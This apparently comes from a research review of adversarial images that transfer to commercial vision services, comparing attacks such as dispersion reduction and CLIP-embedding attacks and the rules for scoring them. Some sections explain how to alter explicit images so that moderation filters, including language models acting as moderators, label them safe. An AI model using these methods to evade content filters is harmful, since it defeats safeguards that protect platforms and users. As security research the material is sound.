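The Clarifai test used heavily altered images and covered one task on one service. Companies also sell services that locate objects, flag explicit content and read text, and a platform may run several of them on every upload. Jia and colleagues give the example of pornographic images that carry a web address as illicit advertising. A platform can catch such an image by recognising the nudity or by reading the address, so an attacker needs one alteration that defeats both checks.

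### Why a loss tied to ImageNet classes may not carry over

An attack needs a loss, a quantity that the search raises or lowers by changing the pixels. In the attacks described so far, the loss depends on an ImageNet label, such as the surrogate's probability for "pug". An object detector draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box its own label and confidence, so it has no single probability of this kind. A text reader finds the regions that contain writing and converts each into a string of characters. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), earlier attacks on dedicated text readers used the gradient of a loss that scores the text reader's own output, a gradient that an outsider cannot compute for a commercial service.

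The attacker may also lack a correct label to start from. A photograph of a shop sign, for example, may not fit any ImageNet category. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), a longer version of Jia and colleagues' paper, Lu, Jia and colleagues point out that correct labels are not always available. An attacker could use whatever label the surrogate returns, but if that label is wrong, lowering its probability may do little to hide the writing. Models trained in different ways may also rely on different features. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) gives this as a reason why attacks can transfer poorly even between two kinds of detector.

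Many vision systems share components. A detector usually combines a backbone, which extracts features and often began as an ImageNet classifier, with a smaller task-specific part. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), images crafted against a detector also fooled a model that traces the outlines of objects, cutting its accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5 out of 100. Both models used a ResNet-50 backbone. If a commercial service uses a familiar backbone, an attack on the backbone's features could work whatever the service's task.

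### How dispersion reduction works

Jia and colleagues' attack, dispersion reduction, targets the surrogate's intermediate calculations and does not use its labels. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly certain patterns appear at each position. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to parts such as eyes. The attack changes the image so that the numbers in a feature map become more alike. If they were all the same, the layers after it could not use them to distinguish a pug from a blank wall. The researchers compare this to lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects in it disappear.

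They measure this contrast by the standard deviation. For a feature map with N numbers t₁, t₂, …, t_N and mean t̄, it is

g = √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² / (N − 1) ).

The attack looks for an image that makes g as small as possible while no pixel value differs from the original by more than 16. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current image through the surrogate up to the chosen layer and compute g.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the pixels.
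3. Use Adam to shift the pixels in the direction that lowers g.
4. Clip the result, so that any value more than 16 away from the original returns to the limit.

Suppose a feature map holds the numbers 0, 2, 10 and 0, which have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.8. Lowering g pulls each number towards the mean, and the search might reach 2, 3, 5 and 2. The mean is still 3, but the standard deviation is now about 1.4, and the strong response in the third position has halved.

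Lu and colleagues give a short argument for why this should damage any task. Suppose a later part of the network computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. A small step that shrinks the standard deviation then changes the score by an amount proportional to

−Cov(w, t) / g,

where Cov(w, t) is the covariance between the weights and the features. If the network has detected something, the large features tend to be the ones with large weights. The covariance is then positive and the score falls, whether it stands for a dog, a letter or nudity.

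The argument treats the features as if the attacker could change them directly, but the attacker can change only pixels, each by at most 16. It also concerns the surrogate's features, so it extends to a commercial model only if that model extracts similar ones, which Jia and colleagues expect for the simple features in early layers. A lower score for the right label changes a classifier's answer only if some other label's score falls less. Services with a confidence cut-off, such as Rekognition, are more exposed because they drop any label whose score falls below it.

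The researchers chose which layer to attack by trying several on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, attacking a middle layer cut the accuracy of another classifier, Inception-v3, to 28.7 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for an early layer and 35.5 percent for a late one. Attacking the middle layer also did the most damage to both detectors they tried. They conclude that middle layers work best for both classification and detection, but their ResNet-152 results support this only for classification. In those results, attacking a late layer hurt both detectors more.

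### Dispersion reduction against four Google functions

Jia and colleagues crafted images on a single surrogate, either VGG-16 or ResNet-152, and sent them to four functions of Google Cloud Vision. They used ImageNet photographs for label and object detection, pornographic images for SafeSearch (Google's explicit-content filter), and photographs of scenes containing writing, from the public COCO-Text collection, for text detection. They drew only 100 images from each collection because, according to Lu and colleagues, query fees ruled out a larger test. The researchers treated Google's response to each unaltered image as correct, so the score before the attack is 100 on every measure.

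The measure for object detection is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the reference box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left only just passes. For each kind of object, the grader goes through the boxes from most to least confident and tracks what share of them are correct (precision) and what share of the real objects they have found (recall). Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the kinds of object. Both missed objects and false boxes lower the score, so Google's score of 32.9 is not the percentage of objects it found.

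The researchers compared their method with two attacks that use ImageNet labels: the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, and DIM. DIM randomly resizes and shifts the image before computing some of the gradients, so that the result depends less on features specific to the surrogate. All three attacks had a perturbation budget of 16. In the table, lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Measure | Surrogate | Dispersion reduction | DIM | Momentum |
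|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label unchanged | VGG-16 | 23% | 39% | 41% |
| Top label unchanged | ResNet-152 | 25% | 49% | 37% |
| Objects (mAP) | VGG-16 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Objects (mAP) | ResNet-152 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| Explicit images flagged | VGG-16 | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Explicit images flagged | ResNet-152 | 31% | 60% | 61% |
| Text located (average precision) | VGG-16 | 20.9 | 29.9 | 38.2 |
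| Text located (average precision) | ResNet-152 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Words read correctly | VGG-16 | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Words read correctly | ResNet-152 | 9.5% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

Dispersion reduction degraded the services' results the most in every comparison except text location with ResNet-152, where DIM was ahead by 0.4 points. Dispersion reduction's lead on explicit content is too large to be explained by the choice of the 100 images. With VGG-16, SafeSearch still flagged 35 percent of the images altered by dispersion reduction (95 percent interval about 26 to 45 percent) and 57 percent of those altered by DIM (about 47 to 66 percent).

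The results for the competing attacks are at least as informative, because they show that a loss tied to ImageNet classes transfers better than the argument against it suggests. The momentum attack used only ImageNet labels, yet Google's text-reading service read about one word in six correctly on the attacked images, and its explicit-content filter missed nearly four in ten explicit images. The researchers did not send Google images with random noise of the same size, so part of this damage may not depend on how the perturbation was computed.

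The comparison also favours dispersion reduction, because the rivals ran for only 20 rounds and Lu and colleagues normally gave their own attack 100. They reran the rivals with 100 rounds and larger steps on public detectors. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the momentum attack then reduced the SSD detector's mAP to 7.0 instead of 13.6, much closer to dispersion reduction's 3.9. On YOLOv3, it slightly beat dispersion reduction, with an mAP of 19.0 against 19.8. The extra rounds probably don't explain dispersion reduction's whole lead, because Lu and colleagues also report that 20 rounds of it did more damage to several detectors than 500 rounds of the rival attacks.

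The changes to the images had an RMSD of at most 16, well below that of the targeted images sent to Clarifai. The Google attack also needed only one surrogate. The two misclassification figures are hard to compare, because a switch from one accurate label to another could count as a misclassification in the Google test, while the Clarifai test counted only labels irrelevant to the photograph. Dispersion reduction can stop a service from recognising what an image contains, but the attacker cannot choose what the service returns instead.

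### Goodman's attack on four labelling services

The Google test added new tasks but covered only one company. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, sent altered photographs of cats to the labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Goodman, who also worked at Baidu's security laboratory, started from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer, which converts the extracted features into labels, on the target service's outputs. The attack then used the same photographs as the retraining.

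Its loss has two parts:

L = [ highest score for a wrong label − score for the right label ] + 0.1 · ‖F(x*) − F(x)‖.

F(x) and F(x*) are the outputs of the last convolutional layer for the original and altered photographs. The attack raises L, which makes a wrong label more likely and moves the features away from the original's. Goodman's second term grows with any change in this last layer's output, whereas dispersion reduction reduces the spread of values in a middle layer's output. Goodman assumed that commercial services mostly adapt public networks such as VGG to their own data, in which case much of the feature extraction would be the same.

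An image "escaped" if the service's top label was not "cat". Goodman reports an escape rate above 90 percent across the services in the summary, but almost 90 percent in the discussion and conclusion. The rate for each service appears only as a curve on a graph. The same researcher, under the name Liu (2019), had already claimed more than 90 percent in a talk at the DEF CON China security conference. The extra feature term raised the escape rate at every step size compared with an otherwise standard attack.

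Before any alteration, Amazon labelled 99 of the 100 cat images correctly, Google and Clarifai 97 each, and Microsoft only 58. At Microsoft, 42 images therefore counted as escapes without any attack, so a 90 percent escape rate there is much weaker evidence that an attack works than the same rate at Amazon.

The size of the changes is also less clear than in the Google test. Goodman reports a step size of 1 to 8 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, above 20 decibels. A ratio of 20 decibels corresponds to an RMSD of 25.5, so the changes could have been slightly larger than those in the VGG-16 images that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai in 2016.

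#### What the service's answers gave away

Goodman calls this a real black-box attack, in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the service, although the surrogate's last layer was trained on the service's own outputs. Elsewhere the paper classes the method as a mixture of a query attack and a transfer attack. The attacker used two queries per image, presumably one to obtain a label for the original and one to submit the altered version. That is far fewer than the average of 104,342 that Goodman cites for the query attack of Ilyas and colleagues, but still more access than Liu and colleagues used at Clarifai.

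The services' answers may not have helped much. Three of the services recognised at least 97 of the 100 cats, so their answers on those photographs mostly matched what anyone could see. Microsoft's answers were more informative because they showed which cats its model already got wrong. The test doesn't show how much the answers helped, because the standard attack that Goodman used for comparison ran on the same retrained surrogate, and there are no results for a ResNet-152 that had not been retrained.

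Goodman also built images with the ensemble method from the Clarifai paper, using five public networks, but reports only their quality, not their escape rates. The quality improved from 26.5 decibels after 10 rounds to 42.5 after 200, equivalent to RMSD falling from about 12 to about 2. Goodman suspects the later images fit the surrogates too closely to still work after a service's preprocessing. This would agree with the laboratory results from 2016, in which images with an RMSD below 2 rarely fooled a second network.

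### Labelling services tested in 2025

Services from four Chinese companies were also vulnerable. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested nine attacks on general labelling services. Their paper uses a perturbation budget of 16. In each round, their own method averages the gradients at 20 points near the current image, each placed in the direction of the previous point's gradient. The table shows the percentage of images that each service classified correctly.

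| Service | Unaltered images | Momentum attack | Niu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3 | 44.8 | 15.7 |
| Tencent | 47.0 | 24.7 | 13.9 |
| Baidu | 48.5 | 29.7 | 10.9 |
| Huawei | 64.3 | 25.0 | 21.7 |

These results are easier to interpret than Goodman's because they include accuracy on unaltered images as well as accuracy under attack. Tencent and Baidu got fewer than half of the unaltered images right, perhaps because their labels don't match ImageNet's. Even so, accuracy fell by 33 to 66 percentage points under the strongest attack and by 19 to 39 points under the older momentum attack. Niu and colleagues do not name the surrogate for this test, so it cannot show whether one public network was enough.

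*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) names its surrogate, a single Inception-v3, in a test of 60 images on Baidu's service. Its looser measure of success requires only a wrong top label, while its stricter one requires the correct label to be missing from the top five. Its attack beat the rival methods by at least 5 percent on both measures. The stricter measure is a better test for a service that returns a list, because an attack that only moves "cat" to second place leaves the correct label in the results.

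Targeted results remain scarce. In the examples shown in *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Google Cloud Vision returned the attacker's chosen class each time, including "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. An older attack succeeded on only one of the same images, a strawberry that Google labelled "tench", a kind of fish. These labels match their targets more closely than any published from the Clarifai test. But a handful of examples doesn't give a success rate, so the results can't be compared directly with the 18 percent from 2016.

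### Explicit-content services tested in 2026

Recent attacks on explicit-content filters also work on features instead of ImageNet labels, but they use different surrogates. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, crafted their images on several public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The attack picks a harmless target picture and searches for an altered image x* that maximises

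Σ cos( fⱼ(x*), fⱼ(target) ),

where fⱼ is the j-th surrogate's embedding and the sum runs over all the surrogates. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. No pixel value may change by more than 8, half the budget of the 2019 Google test, and the search runs for 15,000 rounds.

The researchers took 10 explicit photographs that two commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged with average confidences of 99.5 and 98.4 percent. They altered each photograph separately towards five pictures of dolls and five of teddy bears, which gave 100 images. Both detectors classified all 100 as neutral, with average confidences of 91.8 and 90.7 percent.

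This is a more complete failure than SafeSearch's in 2019, and it took a smaller change to the images. But the services are different, and the sample is narrow because all 100 images come from 10 photographs, each of which both detectors had initially caught. If the two detectors use CLIP or a similar model, the surrogates were also unusually close to the target. An evader does not always need a surrogate. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) got some explicit images past Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's filters with simple edits alone.

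General-purpose models used as moderators can fail in the same way. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) uses three CLIP surrogates to alter sexual and violent images, and shows examples that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified as safe. *MIRAGE* (2026) makes the opposite change to protect photographs from malicious editing. It moves a harmless photograph's embedding towards unsafe content so that commercial image editors refuse to alter the photograph.

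Zhang and colleagues found images with prominent writing harder to attack. They had to raise the perturbation limit from 8 to 32 to make models that answer in sentences mistake one medicine for another, and the answers often still mentioned the text on the box. A 2019 attack on Google's text reader succeeded at a limit of 16, but it only had to make the service misread the words. Zhang and colleagues needed the model to answer about a different product even though the name on the box was still legible.

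## How success is judged when the labels do not match

Researchers have defined success in different ways in the tests so far. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether Clarifai's labels fitted the photograph, Jia and colleagues treated Google's answers to the unaltered images as correct, and Goodman checked whether the top label was "cat". The same responses could therefore produce quite different success rates under different definitions.

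### Why the labels do not line up

Mao and colleagues describe two obstacles to judging whether an attack on a cloud service succeeded. First, the service's labels may be broader or narrower than the surrogate model's classes. The service may return "gun" or "knife" where the surrogate has "weapon", or "sport" where the surrogate has "baseball". Second, each company has its own list of labels, so a researcher who has worked out which of Google's labels correspond to "weapon" has to do the same again for Amazon.

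The other obstacle is that the service returns several labels, whereas an ImageNet photograph has one correct class. For the baseball picture described earlier, Rekognition ranked Baseball (78.9 percent) behind Sports (91.7) and Sphere (86.7). Under a top-1 rule, which accepts only the highest-scoring label, this response would count as wrong even without an attack. If an adversarial version then got exactly the same three labels, it would count as a successful attack.

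A grader can avoid this by accepting "Sports" as correct, but may then make the opposite mistake. If an attack removes "Sphere" and "Baseball" from the response but leaves "Sports" at 91.7 percent, the grader would record the attack as a failure even though Rekognition has stopped recognising the ball.

### Judging by eye or by the top label

Human graders, as used in the Clarifai test, handle synonyms and unexpected labels well, but their errors are likely to favour the result they hope to find.

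A researcher can avoid deciding whether a service's label means the same as the dataset's by comparing the service's top labels for the clean and adversarial images. The attack counts as a success if the two labels differ. *StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) uses this test on Google's service because it does not support all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

A change in the top label can count as a success even when little else has changed. In Google's sample response for a street scene, Street scores only about 0.02 higher than Snapshot. An attack that lowered Street's score by 0.03 would put Snapshot first and count as a success, although the service would still return the same five labels. A correction also counts, as when Google labels a photograph of a wolf "dog" and the altered version "wolf". Both cases inflate the success rate. An attack can also do real damage without counting as a success,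 as when it removes every specific label but a vague one like "Sports" stays on top.

Loss of the top label is a similar rule that counts an attack as successful if the true class does not come first in the adversarial response, whatever the clean response was. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* applies this rule to Baidu's service under the name "Not Max". That service recognises more than 100,000 categories, so it can correctly describe a photograph in many ways without using ImageNet's word for it. Niu and colleagues counted only 48.5 percent of Baidu's answers to unaltered images as correct. If correct answers were equally rare under "Not Max", about half the images would count as successes before any attack.

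The unaltered baseball picture would count as a success under "Not Max" but not under the paper's stricter top-five rule, because Baseball comes third.

Goodman's rule used one broad class, "cat", so that the grader did not have to tell a tabby from an Egyptian cat. Using a broad class for the true content makes an attack harder, because changing the breed no longer counts as success. Attacks that aim for a particular target become easier when the target class is broad, because more labels match it. Goodman's rule still depended on the top label, so a response that ranked "Whiskers" or "Mammal" first would count as an escape even if "Cat" came second.

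### Searching the whole list

Another rule counts a targeted attack as successful if the target appears anywhere in the response. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, used it on Google, which returned ten labels per image. Google's labels do not fully correspond to ImageNet's, so the researchers decided by hand which classes had similar meanings and treated those as the same class.

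In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) also counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class appeared anywhere in the returned list. Their untargeted attack succeeded only if the true class was missing from the entire list. This second standard is demanding because a single mention of the true class, even near the bottom, makes the attack a failure.

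Counting a targeted attack as successful when the target appears anywhere in the returned list of labels is lenient. The target can come tenth with a low score while the true class still comes first, and each additional label is another chance of a match. Merging similar classes raises the success rate further, depending on how broadly the researcher defines similarity. Researchers who decide which classes to merge before they see any adversarial responses cannot adjust the merges to favour the attack.

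### The equivalence dictionary

Mao and colleagues listed in advance which of a service's labels count as a match for each of their own classes. They describe a service's response as a set P of pairs (l, s), where l is a label and s is its confidence, between 0 and 1. For each class c, they sent the service unaltered images of that class, read all the returned labels and picked out the relevant ones by hand. These labels form a set M_c, and the collection of these sets is the service's equivalence dictionary.

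They also set a confidence threshold σ for each service. A class c matches a response P if

there is a pair (l, s) in P with l ∈ M_c and s > σ.

Let c_o be the true class of the original image and c_t the class that the surrogate assigns to the adversarial version. The service has misclassified the image if c_o does not match its response, and the image is matched if c_t does. The two measures are then

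misclassification rate = misclassified images / adversarial images sent,

matching rate = matched images / adversarial images sent.

The rates can vary independently because a response may match both classes or neither. Suppose a researcher alters an image of a baseball so that the surrogate labels it "orange", and the service returns Baseball at 70 percent and Orange at 60 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the image counts as matched but not as misclassified.

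This matching rate differs from the one Liu and colleagues reported because they chose each target before the attack. Mao and colleagues instead treat whatever class the surrogate assigns as the target, even when the attack was untargeted. Their rate therefore measures how often the service makes the same mistake as the surrogate, which may not be a mistake the attacker wanted.

#### Choosing the threshold

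A high confidence threshold removes doubtful labels but also some correct ones. Mao and colleagues measured each service's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs at different thresholds, and looked for one that removed as many low-confidence labels as possible without significantly reducing accuracy. They settled on 50 percent for AWS and Google and 10 percent for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. A common threshold of 50 percent would have made Alibaba and Baidu look much worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

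With a 50 percent threshold, the baseball picture passes because Baseball scores 78.9. At 80 percent, it would pass only if "Sports" were also in the dictionary. For AWS, the 50 percent threshold may have made no difference, since Rekognition's default cut-off is already at least that high.

Mao and colleagues advise anyone who attacks other classes to search for new thresholds. They also caution against using their results to rank the services, because the study used few classes and dictionaries made by hand.

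#### Which way the errors go

D_c is the set of all the service's labels acceptable for class c. The dictionary is too narrow if M_c contains only some of these labels, and too wide if it contains all of them plus others. Mao and colleagues work out the effect of each error.

| Dictionary | Measured misclassification rate | Measured matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too high | Too low |
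| Too wide | Too low | Too high |

If the dictionary for "baseball" lacks the label "Ball", a response of "Ball" counts as a misclassification when the picture shows a baseball, and as a failed match when baseball is the target. A narrow dictionary therefore makes untargeted attacks look stronger and targeted attacks look weaker. Raising the threshold has the same effect, because fewer labels qualify. If a dictionary misses some acceptable labels and also includes some that are too broad, the measured success rate can be too high or too low.

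Mao and colleagues say their method misses very few acceptable labels. They concede that some of their sets of acceptable labels are too broad, such as the one for "baseball", which includes "sports". They expect this to have little effect on their results because all their matching rates are small and most of their misclassification rates are still significant.

That reasoning holds for the misclassification rates, which a wide dictionary can only have lowered, but it is weaker for the matching rates, which a wide dictionary raises. If the sets for two animals both contained "animal", an image altered from one to the other would match its target whenever the service returned "animal", with or without an attack. Some of the small matching rates could come from such overlaps, so they are weaker evidence that targeted attacks transfer.

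Mao and colleagues kept the work manageable by using only ten ImageNet classes, which meant 40 sets of labels for four services. All 1,000 classes would have required 4,000 sets. That is probably one reason researchers who test with hundreds of classes use simpler rules.

### One response under every rule

One printed example from the Clarifai test shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Clarifai labeled the original photograph of a viaduct "bridge", "sight", "arch", "river" and "sky". Liu and colleagues aimed the adversarial version at "window screen", and Clarifai labeled it "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design".

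The example lists the labels in order of rarity, so it does not show which one Clarifai ranked highest. Some of the verdicts below are therefore only probable.

| Rule | Has the viaduct gone? | Has the service returned the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by eye | Yes, though "wall" and "old" could describe a stone viaduct | Probably, because "window" is close |
| Top label differs from the clean response | Probably | Not measured |
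| True class is not the top label | Yes, but probably also true before the attack | Not measured |
| True class is not in the top five | Yes, but probably also true before the attack | Not measured |
| One broad class, "bridge", is not the top label | Probably | Not measured |
| Exact label anywhere in the list | Yes, but probably also true before the attack | Probably not |
| Anywhere in the list, similar classes merged | Probably | Yes if "window" counts as "window screen", otherwise no |
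| Equivalence dictionary with a threshold | Probably | Depends on the dictionary and on the score for "window" |

By most of the rules, Clarifai no longer recognised the viaduct. "Bridge" is presumably a rarer label than "design", so it would probably have been among the five printed labels if Clarifai had still returned it. By the same reasoning, Clarifai probably never returned the exact word "viaduct", even for the original. A rule that requires that word would have counted the unaltered photograph as a successful attack, just as a top-1 rule does with the baseball.

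Whether the attack reached its target depends on how the researcher treats the label "window". Under an exact rule the attack fails, and under a merged rule it succeeds if the researcher considers a window close enough to a window screen. An equivalence dictionary would replace part of this judgement with evidence. To build one, the researcher would send Clarifai ordinary photographs of window screens and see whether it returns "window". If it does, and the researcher accepts the label, the adversarial image is a match as long as "window" scores above the threshold. The match would still only show that Clarifai had detected something like a window, because it might return the same label for any photograph of a house.

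### Published rates under different rules

Three tests on Google each used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, but they used different methods to craft the images and different rules to judge success.

Qin and colleagues look for an adversarial image that keeps working when it is slightly disturbed. They solve

min over x* of max over n of loss(x* + n, y*),

where y* is the target and n is a second perturbation of at most 16 per pixel value. In each round, the search first finds the n that does the most harm to the attack, then changes x* so that the attack works even with that n added. The researchers start doing this only after 100 of the 400 rounds, because it slows progress early on. An image made this way should depend less on the exact position of the surrogate's decision boundaries, which the target service is unlikely to share.

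Liang and Xiao try to make the attack independent of visual style, such as colour and texture. They add a layer to the surrogate network that shifts the mean and spread of its features towards those of another picture, and reject any modified version of the network that no longer classifies the original photograph correctly. In each round, they combine the gradients of ten accepted versions with that of the unmodified network.

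Zhu and colleagues retrain the surrogate so that its gradient points towards images that are more typical of a class. A targeted attack on this surrogate gives the picture recognisable features of the target. In one illustration, where they doubled the perturbation budget to 32 to make the effect visible, a tree frog takes on the look of corn. All the rules depend on the altered image still showing only its original content, which is less safe to assume as such features become easier to see.

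The table gives the main result of each test, along with the 2016 result on Clarifai and the 2025 result on Baidu. The last column shows the best comparison attack from the same test.

| Test | Year | Images | What counts as success | Success rate | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Clarifai | 2016 | 100 | Labels close to the target, judged by eye | 18% | 2% |
| Qin and colleagues, Google | 2022 | 500 | Target among ten labels, similar classes merged | 68.4% (342 images) | 46.4% (232 images) |
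| Zhu and colleagues, Google, targeted | 2022 | 500 | Target anywhere in the list, similar classes merged | 48.6% | 19.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Google, untargeted | 2022 | 500 | True class missing from the list, similar classes merged | 86.6% | 51.8% |
| Liang and Xiao, Google | 2023 | 1,000 | Top label differs from the clean response | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Baidu | 2025 | 60 | True class not the top label, or missing from the top five | Shown only in a chart | At least 5% lower on both rules |

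All the Google results predate the label model that the company released in August 2024.

#### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The two highest rates, 86.6 and 85.2 percent, are almost equal but stand for different achievements. Zhu and colleagues had to remove every trace of the true class from Google's list, while Liang and Xiao only had to change which label came first. For a single set of images whose true class headed every clean response, the rules would be related as follows:

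true class missing from the list ≤ true class missing from the top five ≤ top label changed.

Under Liang and Xiao's rule, Zhu and colleagues' rate would probably have been above 86.6 percent. Under Zhu and colleagues' stricter rule, Liang and Xiao's rate could be anywhere from just below 85.2 percent to far lower, because the published figure does not show how many of the old top labels only fell to second or third place.

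The studies also selected their photographs differently. Zhu and colleagues used only images that Google had labelled correctly before the attack, so no image could count as a success just because Google had never recognised it. Liang and Xiao did not filter their images this way, and their rule for success does not require the service to have labelled the clean image correctly.

The targeted results of Qin and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues are the closest to comparable, since both teams looked for the target anywhere in Google's list. But the 20-point gap does not show that Qin and colleagues' method is better. Each team merged classes by its own judgement, and some target classes may have had close equivalents among Google's labels while others had none. An equally good attack would have a higher success rate with easier targets or a looser standard of similarity.

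The choice of rule can change whether two attacks seem to differ. Zhu and colleagues also tested PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, and Simple, an attack designed for targeted transfer. Their success rates were nearly the same on the untargeted measure, at 50.6 percent for PGD and 51.8 percent for Simple. On the targeted measure, Simple succeeded more than twice as often, at 19.4 percent compared with 8.2 percent for PGD.

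Comparisons within one test are much safer, because both attacks are tested on the same photographs, with the same labels and rule for success. The difference between 342 and 232 successes in Qin and colleagues' test is far too large to be explained by the choice of 500 images. Merging classes generously would have helped both attacks, though not necessarily by the same amount. The Baidu result is weaker, even as a comparison within one test. If its lead of at least 5 percent means percentage points, the smallest lead is three of the 60 images.

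### Finding a usable target

All the targeted tests above started from an ImageNet class and then checked whether the service returned a similar label. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues instead start from a label that the target model can return and look for a class in the surrogate model to use in its place.

The attacker sends the target model some unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes and records the answers in a correspondence matrix. Each row is a surrogate class, each column is a label of the target model, and each entry is the fraction of that class's images that received that label. If the target model labels 80 of 100 lizard photographs "snake", the entry for lizard and snake is 0.8. If the surrogate has no snake class, an attacker who wants the target model to answer "snake" then crafts an image aimed at the surrogate's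 "lizard" class.

To test this, the researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and divided those between the surrogates and the target models so that the two shared no classes. They crafted each image on two surrogates at once, with a perturbation budget of 16, and sent it to six target models. One attack raised the surrogates' probability for the stand-in class, while the other made their intermediate features more like those of the stand-in and less like those of the original photograph. The table shows how often, on average, the six target models returned the exact label the researchers wanted.

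| Wanted label | Stand-in class | Attack on probabilities | Attack on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

A missing class therefore does not rule out a targeted attack, at least when the attack works on features. All six pairs had strong entries in the matrix, but two of them almost never worked. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence is not sufficient for success, though they think their method requires one. Success also depended on the starting photograph. The attack that used lizard to reach "snake" succeeded on 84 percent of monkey photographs but 32 percent of clothing photographs.

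The highest success rate in this experiment, 69.2 percent, came from the attack that targeted a broad class, dogs. The surrogates' dog classes corresponded to two classes in the target models, terriers and retrievers, so the researchers accepted either answer. This may partly explain the higher rate, since the other attacks had only one acceptable answer each.

Success rates were generally lower when the two sets of classes had less in common. In a harder division of the classes, the best pair used trains to reach "large vehicle" and succeeded 44.8 percent of the time. The researchers also used ImageNet surrogates to attack networks trained to recognise places. "Mountain tent" produced the answer "campsite" in 59.5 percent of cases, while "geyser" produced "hot spring" in only 6.6 percent. The ImageNet class "barn" produced the answer "barn" just 20.9 percent of the time, even though the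 two classes share a name.

The correspondence matrix and the equivalence dictionary both start from a service's answers to unaltered images. Mao and colleagues use the dictionary only to grade attacks, whereas the matrix helps an attacker plan one and would also make grading simpler. If the attacker had aimed to make Clarifai return "window", the grader would only have had to look for that exact word, without deciding whether a window is close enough to a window screen.

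Inkawhich and colleagues did not try this on a commercial service. Their target networks had between 15 and 365 classes and gave one answer per image, so a network with no lizard class had to give lizard images another label, and "snake" was often the closest. A service with thousands of labels probably has "lizard", and may return "reptile" and "wildlife" along with it. An attacker would again have to choose a threshold, in this case for how often and with what confidence a label must appear before it counts as a correspondence.

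## How much random noise and changes in the service explain

The rules for judging success are based on whether the labels changed, whatever the cause. A service may fail to return the right label because the attack worked, because any damage of that size would have had the same effect, because it never identified the photograph correctly, or because the company has since updated the model.

Services can return confident labels even for an image with almost nothing in it. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent a single white pixel to one of three large services, which returned labels including "microwave oven", "text" and "sky", with confidences from 51 to 95 percent. A specific wrong label is therefore weak evidence that anything in the image suggested it.

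A new label may also be as accurate as the old one. Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, rotated a street photograph by 120 degrees, and Google's top label changed from "Landmark" to "Architecture". This rotation would count as a successful attack under a rule that accepts any change in the top label.

Researchers can separate the effect of an adversarial attack from the effects of random noise and changes in the service by also testing control images, such as photographs with random noise added. Ideally, they make the adversarial and control images from the same photographs with changes of the same size, send both sets on the same day, and count failures by the same rule. The difference between the two failure rates then shows how much the adversarial computation added.

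### Random noise on Google's service

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, used only random noise. On April 7, 2017, they tested 100 ImageNet photographs on the demonstration website for Google Cloud Vision. They added impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, which at density p sets each pixel value to 0 with probability p/2, sets it to 255 with probability p/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For each photograph, they started at a density of 5 percent and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until Google's labels were completely different from those for the original.

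Changing Google's top label for a photograph took random noise at an average density of 14.25 percent, and 35 percent was enough for every photograph tested. The top label for a teapot became "Biology" at 10 percent, and the label for an airplane became "Bird" at 20 percent. On 40 photographs of faces, Google stopped detecting the face at an average density of 23.8 percent.

These are large changes. Replacing a pixel value x with 0 or 255 at equal odds gives an average squared change of (x² + (255 − x)²)/2, which is smallest for a mid-grey value of 127.5. The RMSD at density p is therefore at least about

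127.5 · √p.

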